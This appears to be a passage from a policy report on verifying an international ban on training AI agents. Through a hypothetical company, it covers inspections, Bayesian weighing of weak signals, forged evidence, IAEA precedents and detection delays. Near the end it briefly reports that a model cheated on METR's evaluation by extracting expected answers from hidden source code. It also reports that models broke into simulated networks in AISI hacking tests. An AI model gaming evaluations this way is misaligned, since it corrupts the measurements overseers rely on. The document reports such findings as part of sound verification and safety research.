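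Scher's catalog has 28 mechanisms. Eight are for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring declared organizations, five for checking declared chips and three for keeping dangerous knowledge and models from spreading. For finding covert projects, he ranks whistleblowers first, intelligence gathering second and sting operations last. In a sting, officials would pose as a covert project and see which researchers would join it or which chip owners would rent to it.

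He considers it straightforward to set up whistleblower channels, interviews and ordinary intelligence work, and to have several employees sign statements that no banned research is under way. The statements would cost little to collect, but he expects them to fail against a highly competent violator. Methods for checking what chips are doing need much more research.

Harack and colleagues are more skeptical of methods that rely on people. They would not let an agreement depend on interviews or whistleblowers, because a state with a lot at stake can staff its project with loyal employees and keep the others away from inspectors. They rate rules on data-center computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They disagree with Scher less than it seems, because their five-year plan relies on hardware that inspectors can reach, while Scher's ranking is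 for projects that inspectors don't know about, where they have no such access.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can't refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

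No state has ever requested such an inspection, probably for political reasons. An accuser has to show some of its evidence, and if the inspectors find nothing, it has embarrassed itself and may have exposed a source.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI adopts the idea with a shorter deadline, requiring the host to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused would have to approve the inspectors, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year.

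MIRI's draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention in that its executive council must agree by consensus before an inspection can start. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The first members of the draft's council would be the United States and China, and the article on inspections makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own territory.

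Twenty inspections are also too few to search the world's data centers without leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. Each inspection would need a specific suspicion, and most suspicions would be wrong. In the earlier example, one insider's report raised the probability of a program to 9 percent. If every inspection request relied on one such report, 20 flawless inspections would find about two programs.

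The speed of inspection matters more for AI than for chemicals. A hall of chips can't be removed in 24 hours, so the procedure suits a rule that limits hardware, but Larkfield could delete its expense-claim tasks in minutes. Searching vehicles at the gate would not stop it from sending a copy over the internet. The chemical convention also lets the host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before inspectors enter. That is reasonable when they are looking for nerve agent, but it would defeat an inspection of training logs.

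### When access exposes secrets

Governments want to cover equipment because inspectors can also be spies. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this as a main reason why arms control is rare. A state will sign an agreement only if it can see enough to trust that the other side is complying, without revealing so much that it becomes too vulnerable itself. More access makes compliance easier to verify but leaves the inspected state more exposed. Sometimes the least access that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely give, so they reach no deal even if both would prefer mutual restraint.

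*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) reports that in the test-ban negotiations of early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The Americans wanted more visits because seismic stations could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity for espionage. The two countries had other disagreements as well, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

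Harack and colleagues say the severity of the problem depends on how sensitive the information is, how much of it is irrelevant to the rule, and how much the other side already knows from its own spying. They cite Saddam Hussein, whose continued obstruction of inspectors looked like evidence of hidden weapons but came partly from his fear that they would learn about the security service that protected him.

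A ban on agents would make this problem worse than a limit on computing would. An inspector can enforce a limit on computing mostly by counting chips and measuring their activity. To show that Larkfield is training an agent, the inspector has to look at its tasks, graders and training code. AI companies guard this material closely, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor because some of it might have leaked.

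Better analysis may not help, because it can also make governments less willing to share data. Daley points out that even a series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, and that a rival could store the figures and learn more from them later with better software. A government that fears this will release less data. The other side then becomes less certain of compliance and its domestic critics demand more access, which makes the first government more fearful.

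Harack and colleagues propose a technical way out. At Larkfield it would work as follows:

1. Trusted hardware computes a short code from the software and data of every job. The code reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if Larkfield changed anything afterward.
2. Larkfield sends the encrypted job to a data center that both sides built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the job matches its code and run tests on it, including secret ones written by the inspector.
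4. Only the result leaves the building.

The inspector could learn, without reading any of the tasks, that a job labeled "experiments" had trained a model on 50-step office tasks. Some chips already have features that could support this, but nobody has built such a system at scale, and it would cover only hardware that inspectors had already examined. Somebody would also have to write a test that reliably distinguishes training an agent from training a tool. Daley considers it unproven that any monitoring of computing could keep secrets safe from a hostile state.

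### Watching the researchers

Several of the proposed methods would monitor people. Scher's catalog includes monitoring software on researchers' work computers, secure offices where personal phones are forbidden, and lie detectors. MIRI's draft would track the employment of people who have worked on restricted subjects or now work on related ones. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use such methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A state that already controls its researchers' travel could use an official list of the most important ones to decide whom to restrict.

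Screening large groups would also harm many innocent people. The CIA and the National Security Agency test all their staff with polygraphs, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. Suppose that 10 of 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies work on covert programs, and that a test flags 80 percent of them and 10 percent of everyone else. It would flag eight guilty people and 499 innocent ones. Baker and colleagues leave lie detection off their list of research priorities because it is so easy to abuse.

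Another of Scher's mechanisms is to have inspectors screen everything that people type into AI systems. Customers would lose privacy here too, and he suggests automated checks that bring in a human reviewer only when necessary.

The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work, is a less intrusive precedent. Scher and colleagues cite it as a model for following researchers' careers. Offering jobs gives people a reason to stay in touch, so a program's staff learn where they are, although those already working in secret would probably not apply.

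### Who could collect what

The marks below are judgments. "Now" means the collector could obtain the signal where it exists, though a careful violator may not leave it. "New powers" means the collector would first need a law, treaty or access right that it lacks. No treaty yet gives inspectors powers over AI, so nothing in the inspector's column is marked "now".

| Signal | Foreign agency | Treaty inspector | Regulator or auditor | Public researchers |
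|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of orders for training tasks | Now | New powers | New powers | Unlikely |
| Job adverts, departures and papers | Now | New powers | Now | Now |
| Large data centers | Now | New powers | Now | Now |
| Undeclared clusters of about 1,000 chips | Unlikely | Unlikely | New powers | Unlikely |
| Agent training on declared chips | Unlikely | New powers | New powers | Unlikely |
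| Unexpected skill in a released product | Now | New powers | Now | Now |
| Skill of a model kept in-house | Unlikely | New powers | New powers | Unlikely |
| An agent's website visits and payments | Now | Unlikely | New powers | Unlikely |
| An insider's account | Now | New powers | Now | Now |

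## How would analysts combine weak signals into a judgment?

Suppose a foreign agency has collected five unremarkable signals about Larkfield. Five engineers left within a year without naming a new employer. A seller delivered 10,000 office tasks. A trade newsletter reported that Larkfield was building an office agent. Larkfield's electricity use rose by a third, and it advertised for engineers who train agents. The agency wants a single probability that Larkfield has a covert program.

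Bayes' rule gives one, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 2 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 49, or one guilty company for every 49 innocent ones. If H is the claim that a company has a covert program and E is a signal, the rule is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds after seeing the signal. The first bracket is the odds before it, and the second is the likelihood ratio. With several signals, the analyst multiplies by each signal's ratio in turn. This works only if the signals are independent among guilty companies and also among innocent ones, meaning that within either group, seeing one signal doesn't change the chance of seeing another.

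| Signal | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a covert program |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 2% |
| Unexplained departures | 1.5 | 3% |
| Order for 10,000 tasks | 2 | 6% |
| Newsletter report | 3 | 16% |
| Higher electricity use | 2 | 27% |
| Job adverts | 1.2 | 31% |

The five ratios multiply to 21.6, so the final odds are 21.6 to 49, or about 31 percent.

These ratios are illustrative. To estimate real ones, an analyst would need to know how often lawful companies produce each signal and how often guilty ones do. The lawful rate is easier to measure. An inspector could count the large orders in sellers' books and check utilities' records for how often a company's electricity use grows by a third. The 1.2 for adverts assumes that five in six lawful developers place them. For the newsletter, the analyst could check how many of its past stories about unannounced products were true.

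It is harder to estimate how often a signal appears among guilty companies, because nobody has publicly caught a covert agent program. One substitute for real cases is an exercise in which a few cooperating companies secretly train an agent while analysts try to identify them. These companies would probably hide less carefully than a real violator facing a fine, so the exercise would make detection look too easy.

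Small errors in the ratios compound. Multiplying all five by 1.2 raises Larkfield's probability from 31 percent to 52 percent, and dividing them by 1.2 lowers it to 15 percent. Missing signals also count as evidence. In the earlier example, insiders reported a program at 20 percent of guilty companies and falsely reported one at 2 percent of the others. The lack of a report therefore has a ratio of 80 to 98, or about 0.8, which would lower Larkfield's probability from 31 percent to 26 percent.

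### Signals with the same cause

Suppose the newsletter's writer heard about the agent from the company that sold Larkfield the tasks. The article would then only repeat what the agency already knew from the order, so analysts would have to remove its ratio of 3 from the calculation. The other four ratios multiply to 7.2, which gives a probability of about 13 percent. Analysts therefore have to trace each report to its original source, as the hundred reports from Curveball showed.

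Larkfield's order, electricity use and adverts may also have a common cause, which is harder to notice because none repeats another. For example, a growing, lawful company buys more, hires more and uses more power at the same time.

As an invented example, suppose 40 percent of lawful companies are growing quickly. A growing company has an 80 percent chance of showing each of these three signals, and so does a company with a covert program. Other lawful companies have a 10 percent chance. Each signal then appears at 38 percent of lawful companies, so its likelihood ratio, comparing companies with covert programs to lawful ones, is about 2.1. An analyst who multiplied the three ratios would get 9.3. But all three signals appear together at about 21 percent of lawful companies and 51 percent of companies with covert programs, so the correct ratio is only 2.5. Collecting more signs of growth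 can't raise it above 2.5, because 40 percent of lawful companies show those signs as often as companies with covert programs do.

If Larkfield's three signals are together worth 2.5 instead of 4.8, its probability falls again, from 13 percent to about 7.

The analyst can do better by looking for evidence that growth would not explain. Growing companies usually have more customers and higher sales, so growth becomes a poor explanation if Larkfield's orders, payroll and power use rise while its sales and declared computing stay flat. Larkfield's 23-point excess on long tasks would also help, because general growth should have improved its model on short tasks as well. Using the more cautious ratio of five from that example, the excess would raise the probability from 7 percent to about 28 percent.

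Evidence about a site also combines well with evidence about its purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some methods of detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from any other underground project. Spies, leaks and interviews can add confidence about whether a secret AI project exists. A company's growth would not make an informant more likely to report such a project, unless the informant was guessing from that growth.

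### Comparing explanations

Growth is only one innocent explanation. To compare several, intelligence analysts can use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method developed by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer. They list the possible explanations and the evidence, then mark how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. They look for evidence that contradicts an explanation, because people tend to collect support for the one they already favor.

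The table compares three explanations for Larkfield. The first three rows list things the agency might already know, and the last two list results it could still look for.

| Evidence | Covert agent program | Rapid lawful growth | Testing for excessive autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use up by a third | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Order for 10,000 long office tasks | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits poorly |
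| Flat sales | Fits | Does not fit | Fits |
| Supposed tests left the model's weights unchanged | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| Engineers privately confirm the declaration | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |

The useful rows in the table are those where the evidence fits some explanations better than others. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has a likelihood ratio of one, so it doesn't help the analyst choose between them, however suspicious it looks. The analyst can also use the table to decide what to check next. If no possible result could count against a covert program, the analyst is repeating the mistake intelligence agencies made over Iraq.

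Experiments with intelligence analysts have not clearly shown that the method makes judgments more accurate. The mark "fits" is also crude, because it could mean that a company with a covert program would show the evidence half the time or always. The table is probably most useful before any multiplication, for finding explanations the analyst had overlooked. For example, Larkfield might have copied its skill from another company's model, and that explanation would need a fourth column.

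### How the IAEA judges a whole country

The IAEA has more experience than any other inspection body in combining different kinds of evidence about hidden activity. Since the early 1990s it has evaluated a country's nuclear activities as a whole instead of one facility at a time, an approach it has called the "state-level concept" since 2004. According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a team for each country examines the country's own reports, inspection results, and outside information such as satellite images, scientific papers and tips from other governments. Most of the information comes from the countries themselves and from the IAEA's own inspections.

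An IAEA team looks for inconsistencies. For example, it can compare the depleted uranium a country has declared with a directory of radiotherapy centers, because some medical machines use depleted uranium as shielding. When an inspector's sample doesn't match the declared work, staff first check for mislabeling, laboratory error or contamination, then raise the mismatch with the country if necessary. The agency describes this as a consistency check and does not describe any calculation of odds.

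The team also works out how the country could obtain material for a bomb, a method the IAEA calls acquisition path analysis. In one of its examples, a country has a declared uranium conversion plant and a declared research reactor. One possible path has four steps:

1. Divert uranium from the conversion plant.
2. Make it into targets at a secret site.
3. Irradiate the targets in the declared reactor to produce plutonium.
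4. Separate the plutonium at another secret site.

Inspectors then plan how to detect each step. The analysis covers what is technically possible and makes no judgment about what the country intends.

An analyst could apply the same method to Larkfield by writing out the ways it could develop an agent. It could buy tasks and train on its declared chips. It could collect recordings of another company's agent and use them for supervised fine-tuning. Or it could download an open model, practice in free environments and rent the chips. Task sellers' records would reveal only the first path. The other company's server logs might reveal that Larkfield had collected the recordings, and cloud bills might reveal the rented chips. Writing out all three paths would make the analyst less likely to repeat the mistake of watching Iraq only for centrifuge parts. On every path, somebody has to run the agent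 on long tasks to find out whether it works, so a check that detected this would cover all three.

Judging which path a violator would prefer, or how long it would take, is much more uncertain. Researchers have tried to make the analysis more systematic, for example in *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015). *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues) describes a November 2014 exercise that tested whether path analysis could also help verify arms-control agreements.

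The IAEA aims for a 90, 50 or 20 percent probability of detecting a diversion of nuclear material, depending partly on the type of material. It uses these targets for declared facilities, but plans its effort against secret activities in more general terms, without a percentage. Allison and Herzog set one parameter of their model to match the 90 percent target and took it to imply that about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment would go undetected. The target is weak support for that figure because it applies to declared material and doesn't measure how often inspectors find secret plants.

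The state-level approach also caused a political dispute, which peaked between 2012 and 2014, according to *Lexical History of the State level Concept* (2021), a study from VCDNP, a research center in Vienna. Member states asked the IAEA to explain and justify the concept. The agency replied that it would use uniform procedures and a fixed list of six objective factors, and that it was claiming no new powers. The approach survived, and the number of countries with tailored plans grew from 53 in 2014 to 133 by the end of 2022, according to the IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach*.

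An AI inspectorate that used Bayes' rule would probably face a fiercer version of this dispute. The rule requires a base rate, and an analyst may think covert programs are more common in some countries than in others. A government would object to being assigned a starting probability of 5 percent if its rival were assigned 1 percent. The inspectorate could assign every country the same starting probability and lose some accuracy in return for their cooperation.

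### Combining measurements by machine

Software can combine measurements that are too weak to mean much separately. Suppose that Larkfield's power use and the data traffic between its chips are both slightly too high for its declared work, and that an innocent company would reach each level in one quarter out of 15. Neither measurement alone would justify an inquiry. But if the two vary independently, an innocent company would reach both levels in the same quarter only about once in 225 quarters.

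Researchers have tested combining weak signals in nuclear monitoring. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) compares ways of using two types of data to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium. Analyzing the two together worked much better than analyzing them separately. When the diversion caused only a small increase in each, only the joint method detected it with a reasonable delay.

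*Data synthesis improves detection of radiation sources in urban environments* (2023) studies networks of radiation detectors that could find smuggled nuclear material in cities. Combining the detectors' readings found sources more often and sooner than using individual readings. The paper also cites earlier work in which close-range searches located sources with more than 95 percent accuracy, but notes that past research used only small networks.

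A third example is the 2020 Beirut explosion. *Trust-Aware Multimodal Data Fusion for Yield Estimation* (2025) combines four types of data to estimate its size, after first giving a separate estimate from each type. The estimate from seismic recordings was 0.34 kilotons, with a 95 percent range of 0.16 to 0.71. The estimate from the crater was also 0.34, with a range of 0.11 to 1.06. Ground shaking and crater formation involve different physics, so an error in one estimate should not cause the same error in the other. That makes the agreement persuasive, although with ranges this wide an exact match must be partly luck. The seismic software was trained on underground nuclear tests but still worked on a chemical explosion at the surface.

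The Beirut case offers limited lessons for AI because everybody knew that something had exploded, and the software had real explosions to learn from. There is no collection of confirmed covert agent programs, so software trained only on lawful companies could do little more than flag unusual companies. Combining data by machine should work better inside a known data center, where inspectors could deliberately train an agent and record the power and network sensor readings.

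Koopmanschap and Barten consider it hard to estimate from public information how well a well-equipped agency would do by combining everything it has. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, the team says that its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

### Planted evidence

Suppose someone anonymously sends the agency training logs that seem to show Larkfield's agent filing expense claims. Such logs would reach the agency from 30 percent of companies with a covert program and, through some innocent mix-up, from 0.1 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 300, which raises a 2 percent probability of a covert program to 86 percent.

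But a competitor or a hostile government may have forged the logs. If forgers would target 2 percent of innocent companies, the likelihood ratio falls to about 14 and the probability to 23 percent. Even perfectly realistic logs would not raise the ratio, because it is limited by how often people forge evidence. To raise it, the analyst needs to find something in the logs that a forger could not have known, such as the exact wording of tasks that a seller delivered only to Larkfield.

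The IAEA has found some tips from other governments credible and others not. It always starts by raising the matter with the country concerned. Doing the same with Larkfield would give the company a chance to expose a forgery if it were innocent, but would warn it if it were guilty.

Forgers can also plant evidence of innocence. Any record that Larkfield could have altered should barely reduce the agency's suspicion, because a guilty company would supply a clean version just as an innocent one would.

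### False alarms and a cheap second check

Even a fairly good combination of signals would mostly flag innocent organizations if covert programs were rare. Suppose an agency watches 200 organizations, one of which has a covert program. Its combined test detects 80 percent of covert programs and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent organizations. The agency should expect 0.8 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 7 percent of its alarms would be correct.

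Reducing false alarms would help much more than detecting more programs. If the test caught every program but still wrongly flagged 5 percent of innocent organizations, 9 percent of its alarms would be real. If it kept the 80 percent detection rate but wrongly flagged only 1 percent, 29 percent of alarms would be real. Frequent testing makes the problem worse. If the agency ran the original test every month, and false alarms were independent from month to month, it would wrongly flag about 91 of the 199 innocent organizations at least once in a year.

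A second check that takes little effort can remove most of the false alarms. It should focus on whether the developer is training the model on long tasks, since that separates an agent from a tool. At Larkfield, inspectors could read 20 tasks chosen at random from the order. They could also compare codes computed from the model's weights before and after a supposed test to see whether the weights had changed.

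Suppose this check catches 90 percent of covert programs and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent companies. If the agency uses it only on the organizations that its first test flagged, 78 percent of those that fail both will have a covert program. Checking those 11 organizations at $50,000 each costs about half a million dollars, compared with $10 million for all 200. The 78 percent figure assumes that the two tests make errors for different reasons. If a violator could fool the second check by showing inspectors an unaltered copy of the model, the inspectors would need to choose which computers to examine.

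Software that only distinguishes training from ordinary use would be a poor second check. Baker and colleagues consider that distinction too coarse for most of the rules they examine, partly because a growing share of training may consist of running models to produce data. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computing goes into the model's attempts at tasks, which look like ordinary use.

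### When to ask and when to accuse

An agency doesn't need to be sure of a violation before it asks a question. Let C be the harm done by acting against an innocent company, and B the harm done by leaving a guilty one alone. If p is the probability of guilt, acting does less expected harm when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose ignoring a covert program does $5 million of harm. If checking an innocent company costs $50,000, an agency should check whenever the probability of a covert program is above about 1 percent. If a false public accusation does $45 million of harm, the agency should accuse a company only when that probability is above 90 percent.

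At 7 percent, Larkfield easily qualifies for the second check. A clean result would lower the probability to under 1 percent, while a bad one would raise it to about 77 percent, enough to justify a deeper investigation but not an accusation. Wrongly treating signals as independent does little harm when the next step is only to ask a question, but much more when it is to accuse. An analyst who had treated all five signals as independent would have started from 31 percent, reached 95 percent after a bad result, and accused the company.

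Baker and colleagues list several steps that inspectors could take when the evidence is ambiguous. The probabilities in the table are rough judgments.

| Step | What it might mean at Larkfield | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | "What were the 10,000 tasks for?" | A few percent |
| Investigate one area more closely | Rerun more of the "experiments and tests" and interview more of the staff | About 10% |
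| Use more intrusive methods | Let inspectors read the training code | About 50% |
| Order a precautionary pause | Switch off the 2,950 chips during the investigation | Depends on how dangerous the agent could be |
| Apply a penalty | Fine the company | About 90%, or less for a partial penalty |

Baker and colleagues point to the permanent commissions used in arms control, where experts from each side meet regularly and can settle ambiguities early. Routine procedures also make it easier to act on moderate suspicion. Baker reports that the IAEA investigates suspected sites much more often under its stronger agreements, where the political bar for an inspection is much lower. By contrast, requesting a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention amounts to an accusation.

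Partial penalties are the most debatable step because they would sometimes punish an innocent company. Baker and colleagues include them to deter violators from splitting a serious breach into many ambiguous ones. If inspectors penalized only near-certain violations, Larkfield could run its program in pieces, each with an excuse good enough to keep the estimated probability of a violation below 90 percent.

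## Would detection come before the agents were finished?

Larkfield's hidden program needs about a year to train its agent on 10,000 tasks with 1,400 chips. An inspector who became sure of the program in the thirteenth month could fine the company, but the agent would already exist. So a signal's usefulness depends partly on how long detection takes.

### Where the time goes

Five things have to happen before anybody stops a covert program:

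1. The program leaves a trace.
2. Somebody collects it.
3. An analyst works out what it means.
4. Other evidence corroborates it.
5. An authority acts.

Evidence can appear while data centers are still being planned. The Decoder describes a Bloomberg investigation of 39 data centers planned in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. Project documents showed that the planners expected to use more than 115,000 Nvidia chips that the United States restricts, although the plans don't prove that the chips ever arrived.

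Even a public trace can take much longer to collect. The Cipher Brief describes a Google engineer accused of taking the company's AI secrets over more than a year. During that time a Beijing startup publicly announced him as its chief technology officer, and he later founded his own AI company. Google detected his uploads only in December 2023. He resigned a week later, after booking a one-way ticket to Beijing.

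Understanding the evidence takes time even with the owner's help. At Anthropic's invitation, METR, the research group that examined the Hugging Face incident, spent 11 weeks inside the company in 2026 to judge how much AI was speeding up its research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain. Inspectors at a company with something to hide would probably need longer.

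Chip smuggling cases show how long all five steps can take together. US prosecutors accused one operation of sending $160 million of Nvidia chips to China between October 2024 and May 2025, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. The indictment became public in December 2025, 14 months after the shipments began and seven months after they ended. C4ADS (2026) found 50 diverted shipments from 2023 to 2025 in trade records and published them in September 2026, between nine months and more than three years after they took place. Governments may have known of some shipments earlier, as they did in the Supermicro case.

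The ranges in the table cover the time from when a signal first appears until somebody could act on it. They are judgments based on a handful of discovered cases, so they are probably too short.

| Signal | First appears | Estimated lag after that | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders for training tasks | Before training | 3 to 12 months if inspectors can read sellers' books; otherwise perhaps never | No measured case; contracts often run by the quarter |
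| Job adverts | Before training | Weeks | Researchers read adverts while they were still open |
| Unexplained departures | Before training | A year or more | No measured case |
| Undeclared chips | Before or during training | 7 months to more than 3 years | Smuggling cases |
| Large new data center | Planning or construction | From before it opens to about 6 years | Plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai; Syria's reactor |
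| Agent training on declared chips | During training | 3 to 6 months with full access; otherwise perhaps never | METR's review of Anthropic |
| Visits to outside websites | Trials | Days to 3 months after a break-in; perhaps never for ordinary use | Incidents of 2026 |
| Skill of a released product | After training | 2 weeks to several months | METR's test of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Insider's report | When staff learn the purpose | Months to 16 years or more | Soviet biological weapons program |

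The signals that say most about purpose tend to appear last. Testing a product is quick, for example. For its preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. But the test can't begin until there is a product, and by then the developer may have moved on. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.)

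### How fast agents improve

METR measures progress by time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It previously estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the revised figures of early 2026, puts the newer pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months.

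METR updated its time-horizon measure in November with tasks that take people far longer and tasks with less clear-cut answers. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) cites MIT Technology Review for the earlier trend, a doubling every four months. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

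Tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that AI models are rapidly getting better at hacking. In April 2026 it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a small, weakly defended simulated network, and it then built harder ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the hardest of these in every completed run, although the institute had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models ran with their cyber safeguards switched off, and the result doesn't show that they could evade a capable security team.

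No developer seems to have published how long a full agent training run takes. The nearest figure is for pretraining. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Gregory Allen cites DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model took 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is 12 days on 10,000 chips, or 83 days on the 1,400 that Larkfield is hiding. The figure excludes the hundreds of experiments before the final run. The RL on 10,000 tasks would need 12 million chip-hours, about four times as many as V3 took.

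### Two calculations

Suppose a covert program keeps pace with METR's trend and inspectors take two years to detect it. At one doubling every four months, the length of task its agent can complete would double six times, a 64-fold increase. If the agent could complete a one-hour task at the start, it could complete a 64-hour task, about eight working days, by the time inspectors detected the program. The table gives the multiple for other detection times and growth rates.

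| Detection lag | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 2 years | 64 times | 11 times | 4 times |

This calculation takes the lag as given. A different calculation treats detection as a matter of chance. With a constant detection rate of *h* per year in place of *pN*, Grimes's formula for leaks becomes

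P = 1 − exp(−*ht*)

At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, the probability that a program has been found is 39 percent after one year and 63 percent after two. The one-year figure is below 50 percent because the rate applies continuously, and only to programs that nobody has found yet.

Larkfield would therefore have a 61 percent chance of finishing its year of training unnoticed. If the formula describes only when inspectors first notice the program, and they need another six months to corroborate and act, their chance of stopping it within the year falls from 39 to 22 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of noticing the program within a year, they would need a detection rate of about 2.3, nearly five times as high.

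A rate of 0.5 is already hard to reach. Even at the highest leak rate Grimes found, leaks alone would produce it only if about 2,000 people knew the secret. The rates of independent signals that could each expose the program add up, so an inspector could also reach 0.5 with five signals that each contribute 0.1.

The rate would also change if Larkfield changed its plans. It could use 5,600 chips and finish in three months, and if the rate stayed at 0.5 a year, the chance of detection would be only 12 percent. But four times as many chips would be much easier to notice. If that raised the rate above 2 a year, the quick program would be more likely to be detected than the slow one.

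### Why a hidden program should be slower

The factor of 64 probably overstates the danger, because METR's trend follows the best models of companies that keep adding chips. *METR Time Horizons* attributes part of the trend's recent speed to growth in the share of computing that developers spend on RL. Once RL takes up a sizable part of their budgets, that share can't keep growing so quickly, and progress should slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's November update does not show a clear slowdown on checkable tasks. Still, a program limited to 1,400 chips would not benefit from growing budgets. If its agent's time horizon doubled once a year, it would grow by a factor of four in two years.

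The trend may also exaggerate what agents can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while extrapolations from benchmarks (standard tests) are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

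By OpenAI's own figures, its agents look more capable at lower success rates. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that their success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. By October they completed four-to-eight-hour tasks 35 percent of the time, a higher rate than they had achieved in March on tasks half as long. The time horizon at these low success rates therefore more than doubled in seven months. The success rate that matters depends on the violator. Larkfield could use an agent that fails two times in three if its staff can easily check the results.

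Even benchmark scores are getting harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that its time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating, which included extracting the expected answer from hidden source code.

The most optimistic estimate of a hidden program's speed is the one behind Plan A, under which 1.5 percent of computing is expected to stay hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, that share would need "somewhere north of a decade" to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI ever faster. At a detection rate of 0.5 a year, the chance of detection within ten years is more than 99 percent. Even at 0.1 a year, it is 63 percent.

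That reassurance has two weak points. The constant rate assumes all violators are equally easy to catch. Suppose half are careless and have a detection rate of 0.95 a year, while the other half are careful and have a rate of 0.05. The average is still 0.5, but after ten years inspectors would have found only about 70 percent of the programs, including nearly all the careless ones and 39 percent of the careful ones. The careful programs are presumably also better run.

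The estimate also depends on when the deal begins. In Plan A's scenario, the deal starts about a year before AI can automate coding. The team considers hidden projects much more worrying if governments wait until AI is already accelerating its own development. By 2040 the scenario relies on better lie detectors and on verification methods that protect secrets, neither of which is proven today. Still, the team thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without these tools.

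The estimate also offers little reassurance about enforcing a ban on agents, since even a slow program would violate it. A detection system that would almost certainly stop a ten-year program would still miss most one-year programs, so a two-year detection lag might be acceptable for preventing runaway AI progress but would be far too long for enforcing the ban.

### What could make it faster

A covert program can also save time by starting with an open model. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If time horizons double every four months, a program that started with such a model would begin with a time horizon between a half and about a third of the best available. AISI's comparison does not cover office work.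 A ban might stop developers from releasing better open models, but it would not remove copies already downloaded.

Stolen methods are harder to limit than stolen chips. One reader of Plan A estimated that a hidden project's 1.5 million H100-equivalents could perform as many operations per second as at least 1.5 million human brains. If that comparison is roughly right, the project would have enough hardware but lack a good enough training method, which a spy can carry out of a company on a memory stick. Plan A limits new training methods to prevent this, but the limits don't help once someone develops or steals such a method. The Google engineer had more than a year to copy files, although the company had strong commercial reasons to stop him.

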